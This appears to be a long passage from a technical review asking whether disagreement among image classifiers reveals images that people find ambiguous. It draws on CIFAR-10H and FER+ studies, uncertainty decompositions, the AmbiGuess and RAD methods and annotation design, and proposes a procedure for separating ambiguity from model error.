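If many people have already labelled the same images, a researcher can check directly whether the images that split models also divide people. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, did this with two collections:

- CIFAR-10H adds about 51 human votes to each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.
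- FER+ consists of small greyscale photographs of faces. Up to ten people assigned each face one of eight expressions, such as surprise, fear or contempt. The test set has 3,572 faces.

Singh and Pakrashi compared eight pretrained classifiers: three ResNets, three EfficientNets and two MobileNets. They trained each one further on each dataset, with a single label per image.

The tests on CIFAR-10H and FER+ used the whole test sets instead of selecting only images that models disagree on. The results therefore show both how often people also disagree on those images and how many of the images that divide people a search for model disagreement would miss.

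### Scoring a split

Vote entropy treats each person, or each model, as casting one vote:

H = −(1 / log K) Σ p(i) log p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of votes for class i and K is the number of classes. The result is 0 if the vote is unanimous and 1 if the votes are spread evenly over all the classes. If four models answer "cat" and four answer "dog" on CIFAR-10H, the vote entropy is log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30.

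Vote entropy ignores how confident the models are. Jensen-Shannon divergence takes this into account by comparing their full sets of probabilities:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

M is the number of models, p_m is the set of probabilities from model m, and p̄ is their average over all models. H is again entropy, but not divided by log K. The table shows the calculation for eight models and two classes in nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms.

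| Probabilities for "cat" and "dog" | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models give 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Four give 0.51 and 0.49, four the reverse | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |
| Four give 0.9 and 0.1, four the reverse | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Four are certain of "cat", four of "dog" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The last row has the highest divergence possible with two classes. Vote entropy is the same in the last three rows, so it doesn't distinguish models that narrowly favor different classes from models that confidently disagree.

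### What a split among models reveals

Singh and Pakrashi sorted every image by whether the people were unanimous and whether the eight models gave the same top label. These are the counts for CIFAR-10H:

| | Models unanimous | Models split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 3,310 | 255 | 3,565 |
| People divided | 5,044 | 1,391 | 6,435 |
| Total | 8,354 | 1,646 | 10,000 |

And these are the counts for FER+:

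| | Models unanimous | Models split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 815 | 186 | 1,001 |
| People divided | 1,195 | 1,376 | 2,571 |
| Total | 2,010 | 1,562 | 3,572 |

The percentages most useful to a tester follow from these counts.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People divided, among all images | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| People divided, among images that split the models | 84.5% | 88.1% |
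| People divided, among images on which the models agreed | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| Models split, among images that divided people | 21.6% | 53.5% |
| Models split, among images on which people agreed | 7.2% | 18.6% |

People were usually divided on the images that split the models, but they were also divided on most images overall, so a split raises the probability that people were divided only from 64.4% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10H and from 72.0% to 88.1% on FER+. In both collections, the models were about three times as likely to split on an image that divided people as on one where people agreed.

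Agreement among the models is weak evidence that people agree. A tester who looked only at images the models disagreed on would miss 78% of the photographs and 46% of the faces that people disagreed on.

The models disagreed on 255 CIFAR-10H photographs and 186 FER+ faces for which every person gave the same answer. At least one model must be wrong on each of these images, which make up 15.5% of the model disagreements on CIFAR-10H and 11.9% on FER+.

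Singh and Pakrashi emphasise the images on which the models agreed but people did not, which make up 50.4% of CIFAR-10H and 33.5% of FER+. They call these a critical failure because the models' agreement hides the ambiguity. However, the totals alone make most of these cases unavoidable. In CIFAR-10H, people were divided on 6,435 photographs and the models on only 1,646, so the models must have agreed on at least 4,789 of the photographs that divided people. The actual number was 5,044. For FER+, the minimum was 1,009 and the actual number was 1,195.

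A fairer test compares the models' results with the best possible results. The models disagreed on 1,646 CIFAR-10H photographs, so their disagreements could have found at most 25.6% of the photographs that divided people. They found 21.6%, while choosing the same number of photographs at random would have found 16.5%. On FER+, the maximum was 60.8%, the models' disagreements found 53.5%, and random choice would have found 43.7%.

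### How often the majority of models was wrong

Singh and Pakrashi also counted the images on which most of the models missed the correct label, but only for some of the groups.

| Group of images | Images | Majority of models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, people divided, models unanimous | 5,044 | 8 (0.2%) |
| FER+, people divided, models unanimous | 1,195 | 103 (8.6%) |
| FER+, people divided, models split | 1,376 | 497 (36.1%) |

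Among faces that divided people, the models' majority answer was about four times as likely to be wrong when the models disagreed as when they agreed. Disagreement between models therefore helps predict mistakes even among images already known to divide people.

But the correct label for a face is the one that the most people chose. If five of ten people see sadness, four see a neutral face and one sees fear, a model that answers "neutral" counts as wrong. Some of the 497 mistakes are probably defensible readings of this kind.

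All eight models gave the same wrong answer on each of the 103 faces in the second row. Ambiguity may explain some of these shared errors, but probably not all shared errors on faces. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined deployed systems that recognise emotions in FER+ faces. The systems tended to succeed and fail on the same faces at every level of human disagreement, including when all the annotators agreed.

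### One vote in fifty

Singh and Pakrashi count an image as "divided" if even one vote differs from the rest. This matters most for CIFAR-10H, where each image has about 51 votes. If every photograph were perfectly clear and each person clicked on a wrong label 2% of the time, about 64% of the photographs (1 − 0.98⁵¹) would still get at least one wrong vote and count as divided.

Slips of this kind are plausible. In the study that introduced CIFAR-10H, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), participants had to click one of ten labels around the image as quickly and accurately as they could. Each person labelled 200 images, with an obvious image after every 20 as an attention check. The researchers removed only the 14 people, out of 2,571, who got fewer than 75% of these checks right.

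The number of voters also affects the comparison with models. Eight models that each erred at random on 2% of the images would split on 15% of them, close to the actual 16.5%. Real mistakes cluster on difficult images, but much of the gap between people and models on CIFAR-10H could still come from comparing 51 voters with eight.

The vote entropies imply that most of the divided photographs in CIFAR-10H had only one or two dissenting votes. The average entropy over all photographs is 0.075, and most of the divided ones are well below that. One dissenting vote out of 51 gives an entropy of 0.04, and two for the same class give 0.07.

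The FER+ results are better evidence about ambiguity than the CIFAR-10H results. With ten votes per face, a 2% rate of slips would affect only 18% of faces, but people disagreed on 72%. The average vote entropy among the faces they disagreed on is about 0.34, roughly the value for an even split between two expressions.

### Stricter tests of human division

A rank correlation accounts for how divided people were, so it doesn't need a cut-off. The rank correlation between the eight models' vote entropy and people's vote entropy was 0.315 on CIFAR-10H and 0.421 on FER+. The low figure for CIFAR-10H is partly unavoidable, because much of the human ranking depends on whether an image got one stray vote or two.

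A single model could predict human disagreement better than the whole group. On FER+, the entropy of one EfficientNet's probabilities had a correlation of 0.554 with human disagreement. Across the eight models, this correlation ranged from about 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from about 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+.

The models also disagreed most on the same categories as people did: contempt, disgust and fear on FER+, and deer and cats on CIFAR-10H. The models therefore matched people better on which classes are confusing than on which individual images are.

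Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tried stricter cut-offs for human disagreement on FER+. They trained five copies of DINOv2, a vision transformer, with different random seeds and one label per face. They then tested whether the average entropy of the five models could identify the faces people disagreed on most. The AUROC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.836 for the most divided half of the faces and 0.931 for the most divided fifth.

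Models are therefore much better at recognising which faces sharply divide people than they appear to be when a single dissenter is enough to count a face as divided. A stricter cut-off would probably matter even more on CIFAR-10H, which Inoshita and Ueno did not test. For example, a photograph could count as divided only if at least five people chose the same alternative label.

Another limitation is that all eight of Singh and Pakrashi's models are convolutional networks from just three families, so they may share tendencies that a transformer or a multimodal model would not have. A more varied group would probably disagree on more images, but it isn't clear whether people would also disagree on those additional images.

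They divided the disagreement between model families by the disagreement within families, and this ratio tended to be lower on images that divided people more (correlations of −0.18 on CIFAR-10H and −0.31 on FER+). This mildly supports the claim from the Re-Align Challenge that disagreement between similar models is a better sign of ambiguity. But the ratio means little when models hardly disagree, as on most CIFAR-10H images, because both numbers are tiny.

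### What single labels teach a model

Suppose that 70% of people see surprise in a certain kind of face and 30% see fear. If the training set records only the majority's choice, every such face is labelled "surprise", and a model fits the labels best by answering "surprise" with complete certainty. Singh and Pakrashi therefore regard their models' confident agreement as the expected result of standard training.

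Training on the full distribution of human votes brings a model's uncertainty closer to people's, though not always by much. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, compared the entropy of model probabilities with the entropy of human votes. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation rose from 0.22 with ordinary training to 0.34 when training included human votes. On a set of noisy ImageNet photographs, it rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Peterson and colleagues also found that training on human votes gave networks a more human-like pattern of uncertainty.

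On FER+, however, Inoshita and Ueno found hardly any difference between training on the distribution of votes and training on single labels. A model trained on the distribution reached a correlation of 0.671 with human disagreement, while the average entropy of their five models trained on single labels reached 0.657. Perhaps faces near the boundary between two expressions get one label about as often as the other, so a model can learn from single labels that such faces are ambiguous.

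### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many researchers expect, on theoretical grounds, that disagreement between models can reveal something about its cause. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an influential survey, gives the example of a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. This forecaster's uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. A forecaster who puts the chance at 20% based on little data also has epistemic uncertainty.

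A photograph of a shore that could belong to a lake or the sea would cause aleatoric uncertainty, because more training can't supply evidence that the photograph lacks. A clear photograph of an animal that was rare in the training set would cause epistemic uncertainty, which training on more examples of that animal should remove.

Rearranging the formula for Jensen-Shannon divergence gives a way to measure the two:

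H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + D

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy of the models represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the divergence between the models represents epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this decomposition as standard in several applications, including choosing which examples people should label. In the earlier table, the eight models that all answer 50–50 have only aleatoric uncertainty, while the eight that are certain but split evenly have only epistemic uncertainty.

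On this theory, disagreement should show that the models have more to learn, not that the image is ambiguous. Well-trained models would all give "lake" and "sea" about the same probability and so would agree. The weak correlation between model and human disagreement would then be good news, because model disagreement would pick out images the models have yet to learn about.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It treats variation in one model's answers as a sign of ambiguity in the data and disagreement between models as a sign of the models' limitations. It also warns that models with similar training data or designs can agree even when they lack the relevant knowledge.

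### Why the two are hard to separate

If the theory worked well in practice, average entropy would correlate with how much people disagree, and disagreement between models would not. The table shows both correlations. The figures for model disagreement use vote entropy in Singh and Pakrashi and Jensen-Shannon divergence in Inoshita and Ueno.

| Study and images | Average entropy of the models | Disagreement between the models |
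|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pakrashi, CIFAR-10H | 0.363 | 0.315 |
| Singh and Pakrashi, FER+ | 0.572 | 0.421 |
| Inoshita and Ueno, FER+ | 0.657 | 0.586 |

Average entropy tracks human division more closely than disagreement does in each comparison, as the theory predicts, but disagreement tracks it too. Disagreement was also only slightly better than average entropy at detecting unfamiliar images, its intended use. When Inoshita and Ueno made the faces unfamiliar with noise, blur and other effects, disagreement detected the distorted images with an average AUROC of 0.599, against 0.587 for average entropy. Disagreement had a higher AUROC, 0.754, on 176 images that did not show faces.

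Inoshita and Ueno still consider the separation useful because each measure is more closely related to its intended target than to the other one. But the differences are small, and a tester couldn't use them to tell with any confidence whether a single disputed face is ambiguous or the model hasn't learned enough to classify it.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found the same problem on a larger scale, testing twelve methods that estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Most of the methods had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with how much people disagreed in ReaL, the 2020 relabelling of ImageNet.

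Later papers drew broader conclusions from these results. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) notes that epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between annotators as well as aleatoric ones did, and concludes that the two can't be separated exactly. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that aleatoric estimates of this kind were better than epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, which epistemic estimates are meant to do. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to the two-way division itself, because researchers need many more than two concepts.

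One reason to expect some overlap is that ambiguous images are often unusual too. Mucsányi and colleagues found that ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images, so models train on fewer of them and have more epistemic uncertainty about them. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar effect in brain scans. A poor scan contains less information, but it also differs from the scans used in training, and the difference may be larger for one program than for another. The programs then disagree, and it is hard to tell which cause is responsible.

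de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, conclude from this overlap that a high correlation doesn't prove that the estimates have failed. They ran a more direct test by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on fewer images should raise only epistemic uncertainty, and shuffling some of the training labels should raise only aleatoric uncertainty.

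For ImageNet networks trained from scratch, disagreement behaved as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. It rose when there were fewer training images and hardly changed when labels were shuffled. Average entropy failed as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty because it also changed with the number of training images. But when de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10, disagreement was low and tracked aleatoric uncertainty more closely than epistemic uncertainty.

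Singh and Pakrashi's networks were also pretrained, so their disagreement may have the same defect. The comparison is imperfect because their eight networks had different designs and did not start from identical weights. De Jong and colleagues also measured averages over whole datasets, and they acknowledge that good separation on average does not guarantee good separation for individual images.

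### What disagreement measures instead

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more training data removes. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition conflicts with the usual way of measuring epistemic uncertainty.

In the proof's example, a hidden coin flip determines the label of every type 1 input, but the training set contains only type 0 inputs, whose labels are unrelated to the coin. More type 0 data would never reveal how the coin landed, so by the definition the uncertainty about type 1 isn't epistemic. The standard measure counts all of it as epistemic, because someone who knew the result of the flip would have no uncertainty. A single labelled type 1 example would also remove the uncertainty.

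This means a larger training set may still leave gaps in what an image model has learned if the set lacks the right kind of image. For example, a million more photographs of adults might not help a model recognize babies' expressions.

Young also proves that disagreement between trained networks can be a poor measure of ignorance in two idealised situations. In the first, training leads every network to the same best predictor, so disagreement falls to zero even if real uncertainty remains. In the second, the networks fit their training data exactly, so their disagreement comes from their random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the researcher chose.

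*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also finds that disagreement between copies of a network reflects randomness in training, but views this more favourably. In its experiments, this randomness caused more variation than drawing a different sample of training data did, so disagreement captured most of the uncertainty that the paper set out to measure. The two papers differ mainly over whether variation between training runs counts as a lack of knowledge. A tester who changes how the networks are trained can change which images they disagree on.

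Human votes also mix the two kinds of uncertainty. A participant may hesitate because a blurred animal could be either a deer or a horse, or because they are bad at recognising deer. Mendes and colleagues assume that people's ignorance is low for everyday objects, but acknowledge that the votes measure only total uncertainty.

### Images made to be ambiguous

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, avoided some of these difficulties by making their own ambiguous images. Their program, AmbiGuess, trains a network on two classes at a time, such as the digits 3 and 8. The network compresses each image to a point on a plane and learns to redraw the image from that point. Training pushes the two classes into separate clusters, and AmbiGuess then draws new images from points between the clusters.

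They made 10,000 test images of digits and 10,000 of clothing this way, and asked whether various scores could distinguish them from ordinary images. One score was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between 20 networks, which they called mutual information. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Entropy of the average of 20 networks | 0.97 | 0.89 |
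| Divergence between 20 networks | 0.84 | 0.57 |

This is closer to what the theory predicts. On clothing, disagreement detected ambiguity little better than guessing, while the entropy of a single network detected it well. On digits, disagreement was a fairly good detector too, which the theory doesn't explain.

Weiss and colleagues included similar ambiguous images in the training data so that the test images would be ambiguous but not unfamiliar. This makes the experiment clean, but ordinary classifiers aren't trained this way. The study is also dated, since it used small greyscale images and networks that were simple even for their time.

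Unlike Wei and colleagues, who ran an experiment with people for variMNIST, Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 images from each set themselves. They found that most of the digits were ambiguous as intended, though one supposed mixture of 0 and 1 was plainly a 0. Most pairs of clothing classes can't be combined into a realistic ambiguous image, so many of the clothing images were overlays, such as a shoe on top of a bag.

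High entropy was also a much less reliable sign of ambiguity in ordinary digits. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images for which an ordinary classifier's predictions had the highest entropy, and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. Many of the rest were clear digits that the classifier had failed to recognise with confidence, or shapes that weren't valid digits.

Newer models can also fail to detect ambiguity that people see. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, had the multimodal model Qwen2.5-7B describe the same image several times. Adding noise to a photograph made the descriptions vary more. But the model's descriptions of a galaxy were all much alike, even though annotators had disagreed about whether the galaxy had spiral arms. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the model lacked the knowledge of galaxies needed to detect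 the ambiguity. They tested one model's consistency with itself, but several models lacking the same knowledge could agree with each other for the same reason.

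## How the cases compare, and how disputed images can be sorted into ambiguity, error and artefact

The table compares the main searches for disputed images. It also includes two studies, one by Guo and one by Singh and Pakrashi, that covered whole test sets and so showed which images the models disagreed on.

| Case | Models compared | Score for disagreement | Source of the images | Check by people | Result |
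|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (MAD) | 11 classifiers, in pairs | WordNet distance between confident labels | Flickr photographs | Five annotators | One right 53.5%, both right 32.9%, both wrong 13.6% |
| Golan and colleagues | 9 digit and 7 photograph classifiers, in pairs | Lowest of four probabilities | Made from noise | 30 people per run | At least one model wrong on each image |
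| Wei and colleagues | 5 digit classifiers, in pairs | Loss that rewards confident conflict | Made by a diffusion model | About six answers per image | People divided on under 3% to over 35%, depending on the digits |
| Reznik and colleagues | 4 ImageNet classifiers | Conflict between two target classes | Made by BigGAN | Ten people per image | Each classifier matched people on 49% to 51% |
| Cheung and colleagues | 1,355 models together | Share of model pairs with the same label | ImageNet and ObjectNet | None reported | Unknown |
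| *Consensus vs. Controversy* | 12 classifiers | Spread of the top probabilities | ImageNet | None reported | Unknown |
| Guo | 66 classifiers | Number that miss the recorded label | ImageNet | An existing relabelling | About 30% of labels wrong where 40 to 65 models missed |
| Re-Align winners | About 141 models | 1 minus average CKA | ImageNet dogs | None | Unknown |
| *Maximally Disagreeing Images* | 20 models | Weighted distance between features | ImageNet | None | Unknown |
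| Liu and colleagues (AuditDM) | One multimodal model against others | Whether answers differ in meaning | Photographs, some edited, with new questions | 1,000 pairs checked by hand | Target wrong 81.3%, ambiguous 11.5%, unanswerable or shared failure 7.2% |
| Singh and Pakrashi | 8 classifiers | Vote entropy | CIFAR-10H and FER+ | About 51 and up to 10 votes per image | People divided on 84.5% and 88.1% of split images |

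### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

The studies count different things, so an average of the percentages in the last column would not describe any real collection of images. Singh and Pakrashi call a photograph divided if one person in 51 dissents, whereas Wei and colleagues would require at least six dissenters who all chose the same alternative.

Whether an image counts as ambiguous or as a model error also depends on the question annotators are asked. The MAD annotators could accept both "guacamole" and "mortar" for one photograph, but Wei and colleagues let people give only one answer. If nearly everyone answered "guacamole" under that rule, the photograph would count as an error by the classifier that named the mortar.

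The searches also removed different kinds of images before anyone checked them. The MAD competition excluded photographs that left a classifier unsure or that most annotators found difficult, and AuditDM skipped questions to which the models gave many different answers. Both rules probably remove some ambiguous cases, but not the same ones.

### The same split means more when models make fewer mistakes

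Even with one definition of ambiguity and one score, the share of disputed images that are ambiguous depends on how good the models are. Bayes' rule gives this share:

P(ambiguous | split) = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × c)

Here a is the share of all images that are ambiguous, s is the share of ambiguous images on which the models disagree, and c is the share of clear images on which they disagree.

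Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of 10,000 images are ambiguous and the models disagree on 60% of those. That gives 300 ambiguous images in dispute. The other 9,500 images are clear, and the table shows the results for two rates of disagreement on them.

| Clear images that split the models | Disputed and ambiguous | Disputed and clear | Ambiguous share of disputed images |
|---|---|---|---|
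| 10% | 300 | 950 | 24% |
| 2% | 300 | 190 | 61% |

Both rows use the same photographs and the same people's opinions of them. A disputed image is usually a clear one that some model got wrong when the models are weaker, and an ambiguous one when they are stronger. A tester who validated a disagreement score in 2020 can't assume it means the same thing with 2026 models.

Better models don't necessarily move the result in this direction. If they also split less often on ambiguous images, say on 12% instead of 60%, the share goes back to 24%. The share depends on the ratio s / c, which is 6 in that case and in the first row, but 30 in the second row.

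In the study by Singh and Pakrashi, this ratio was only about 3. At that ratio, if only 5% of images were ambiguous, about 14% of the disputed ones would be, far below the 84.5% for CIFAR-10H. (A stricter definition of division would probably change the ratio as well.)

Models can disagree often on items that people find clear. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) used eleven models to judge whether an answer in a conversation about images matched a reference answer. The models were unanimous on only 27.8% of conversations, while two people who judged a sample of 400 agreed on 97.5%. Even if the models split on every conversation that divided the people, those conversations would make up only about 3.5% of the models' splits. A low error rate per model can produce this pattern in a large group, since eleven judges who each erred independently on 10% of conversations would be unanimous on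 about 31% of them.

How often the same models disagree can also depend on how long they reason. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four multimodal models read which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. All four gave the same direction for 31.8% of the symbols in their fast mode and 43.8% when they reasoned for longer. Each symbol has one correct direction, so at least one model was wrong whenever they disagreed.

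### A procedure for sorting disputed images

No single test separates ambiguous images from errors and artefacts. A tester can narrow down the explanation in six steps, the first three of which need only computers.

1. Match the inputs and run the models again. Every model should receive the same part of the photograph and the same question, with the pixel scaling it was trained for. If the split disappears, it was an artefact of the comparison. For scores based on features, this step also means putting the models' features into shared coordinates.
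2. Retrain the models, or sample their answers again. If copies of one model split on the image as often as different models do, differences in design are not needed to explain the split. This doesn't show whether the image is ambiguous or merely hard.
3. Make small changes to the image that should not affect the answer, such as a slightly different crop. If a model's answer flips, the image lies near one of that model's boundaries, which people may not share.
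4. Ask several people an open question, such as "What does this show?", and then a forced choice between the models' answers. The open question has to come first, because the forced choice reveals the candidates. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to both, a model that answered differently has probably made an error.
5. Let people accept several labels, reject all of them, or say that they can't tell. This separates pictures with several correct labels from pictures that lack the evidence for any.
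6. Mix in randomly chosen images, without telling people which are which. The control shows whether disputed images are more often ambiguous than ordinary ones, and supplies the value of a in Bayes' rule.

Even when multimodal models receive matching inputs, the software that reads their answers can create disagreements. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models the full list of ImageNet classes. About 27% of the answers from one model, LLaVA-OneVision, were not on the list. Its accuracy was 52.8% when those answers counted as wrong, and 62.8% when the software replaced each with the listed class closest in meaning. Another model, InternVL3.5, gave answers outside the list for only 0.9% of images. A strict comparison of the two would therefore record many disagreements that are only about wording.

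Few testers can afford to retrain a large multimodal model, but they can ask it the same question repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 simple questions, six times each. Their strictest score requires a model to answer four related questions correctly every time. About half of the shortfall on this score came from questions that a model answered correctly on only some attempts. So when two models disagree after one attempt each, either might answer differently if asked again.

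The next table shows how people would probably respond to four kinds of disputed image. These are expected answers, not results from an experiment.

| Image and models' answers | Open question | Forced choice | Several labels or none allowed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk with a monitor: "desk", "monitor" | Some name each | Divided | Both accepted | Ambiguous, with two correct labels |
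| Shore: "lake", "sea" | "Shore" or "beach" | Divided | Many can't tell | Ambiguous, with too little evidence |
| Bat: "bird", "bat" | "Bat" | "Bat" | Only "bat" accepted | One model is wrong |
| Pattern like noise: "3", "7" | Nothing recognisable | Possibly a majority for one digit | Neither accepted | Both models are wrong |

The forced choice alone would not distinguish the desk from the shore, and it could make the noise look like a clear digit that only one model got wrong. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives a reason to take these problems seriously. It reanalysed an experiment in which people had seemed able to guess how networks classify deceptive images, and added new experiments. People and networks agreed only weakly, and how much they agreed depended heavily on the design of the experiment.

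Asking twenty people about each image would be enough to find most minority readings. If 20% of all people share a reading, there is only about a 1% chance that none of the twenty will give it.

Letting people accept several labels can change whether many model answers count as errors. Kisel and colleagues had annotators mark every ImageNet object in 31,250 images from 625 classes, and 37.9% of the images received more than one label. The annotators then rechecked images on which the model GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, with anonymised predictions from two models shown alongside. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, they replaced that label with GPT-4o's answer or added the answer to it. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors were therefore mistakes or omissions by careful annotators. But the annotators rechecked only disputed images, and the predictions may have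 swayed them. A random control would show how many labels people revise when no model has disagreed.

Once people have answered a question about the images, a tester can compare the models' answers with theirs separately for clear and unclear images. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares 19 multimodal models with people on which object matters most in a scene, and sorts the scenes into four groups by how reliably people agree. In three of the groups, people matched each other significantly more often than the models matched people, so human disagreement doesn't explain the gap in those groups.

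### Small changes to the image: the RAD method

Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, combine the second and third steps of the procedure. Their method, published in August 2026, trains a set of about equally accurate models and creates many slightly changed versions of each item. It then records every model's answer to every version and computes two scores. One measures how far the models agree with each other, and the other how stable each model is across the versions. Both use a statistic called Gwet's AC1:

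AC1 = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For agreement between models, p_o is the share of model pairs that give the same answer, averaged over the versions, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Stability is calculated from pairs of versions within each model instead. AC1 is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose four models each classify four versions of a photograph. If two models always answer "cat" and two always answer "dog", only two of the six model pairs agree, so p_o is 1/3. Half of all answers are "cat" and half are "dog", so p_e is 0.5 and AC1 is −0.33. Each model gives the same answer for all four versions, so the other score is 1. The table shows this pattern and three others.

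| Answers from the four models | Agreement between models | Stability of each model | Interpretation in RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All always answer "cat" | 1 | 1 | The prediction is robust |
| Two always answer "cat", two always "dog" | −0.33 | 1 | The models have learned different boundaries |
| All answer "cat" to two versions and "dog" to the other two | 1 | −0.33 | The photograph lies on a boundary that the models share |
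| Two answer "cat" to the first two versions and "dog" to the rest, and two do the reverse | −0.33 | −0.33 | The models differ and are also unstable |

An ordinary search for disagreement would miss the third pattern, because all four models give the same answer to any one version. Yet a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 could easily produce this pattern, and RAD is useful for finding such cases.

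Singh and colleagues tested the method with 25 decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks, and 100 versions of each item. Most of the data were tables of numbers, but they also included the MNIST digits. Predictions were right 91% of the time for items with two high scores and close to chance for the rest. Using RAD to decide which predictions to withhold did not work significantly better than simply using the models' agreement on the original item.

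These results show that RAD can find unreliable predictions, but they can't show that model disagreement is a sign of ambiguity as people judge it. RAD defines ambiguity as disagreement between equivalent models, on an item or on its neighbours, so every disputed image counts as ambiguous, including an obvious bat that half the models call a bird. Testing for a link with human judgement requires a measure of ambiguity that doesn't come from the models being tested.

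The experiments with artificial data partly meet this requirement. Singh and colleagues controlled how much two classes of points overlapped, and more points received low scores as the overlap grew. But nobody has shown that photographs behave the same way. Singh and colleagues also state that the scores depend on the models, and that neural networks might flag different items from decision trees.

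*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) defines an image as ambiguous if it supports at least two plausible interpretations, one of them unsafe, and no visible detail settles which is correct. An example is a pile of unlabelled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. This definition doesn't mention models, but the researchers used three multimodal models to choose their test images, keeping those that the models unanimously called ambiguous. This is the reverse of a search for disagreement, since the models' agreement marks an image as ambiguous, but it has the same weakness unless people confirm the verdicts.

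### How the question changes people's answers

People's judgments are the best available standard for ambiguity, but they depend on who answers and what the question is. Parrish and colleagues examined both factors using the image-label pairs from CATS4ML, their contest with ten participants. Raters in the United States, India and Canada judged the pairs.

Some labels divided people far more than others. Raters did not reach a two-thirds majority on 87% of the pairs labelled "coach", 52% of those labelled "bird" and 8% of those labelled "chopsticks". A coach may look like anyone else at a sports ground. With birds, raters often disagreed about what should count as one, such as a painting, a team mascot or a roast chicken.

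Raters' answers differed by location for some images. For an artistic depiction of a bird, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. Over the whole dataset, though, location mattered least. After allowing for differences between individual raters, it explained 1.0% of the variation in answers by itself, compared with 5.7% for the label and 7.9% for the task.

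In the first task, raters said whether a label applied to an image. In the second, other raters saw a machine's verdict on the label and said whether the machine was right. The outcome ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") differed between the tasks for 35.8% of the 8,326 image-label pairs included in both. Only 15 pairs went from a clear "yes" to a clear "no" or the reverse. But of the 3,673 pairs that were ambiguous in the first task, 51% had a clear majority in the second.

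In one of the 15 reversals, 74% of raters who were asked directly said that the image did not show a canoe. When a different group was told that a machine had found a canoe, 71% said that the machine was right. Such reversals can't be attributed entirely to the wording, because different people did the two tasks and no Canadians took part in the second.

ImageNet's labels have a similar history. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the original annotators only confirmed or rejected one proposed label for a photograph, without knowing the other classes. An annotator shown a desk with a monitor on it can truthfully confirm "desk" without being asked about the monitor.

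The same photograph can be clear under one wording of a question and ambiguous under another, so a human check of disputed images should report the exact question, the answer options and who the raters were.

### Choosing questions by known error

*Humanity's First Exam* instead uses questions that are easy for people and that at least one of five models answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. Researchers at Google wrote new questions for it, which also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. One example asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

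Kelly and colleagues wrote four variants of each question, which at least one model also had to get wrong, and ended up with 315 families of five questions. Four people then answered the original question in each family without tools, and at least three of them got it right in 251 families. The researchers audited these 251 families and removed another 115 because the questions were ambiguous, the reference answers were wrong, the variants had changed the task or the automatic grader had trouble with them. They kept four questions from each of the remaining 136 families, for a total of 544.

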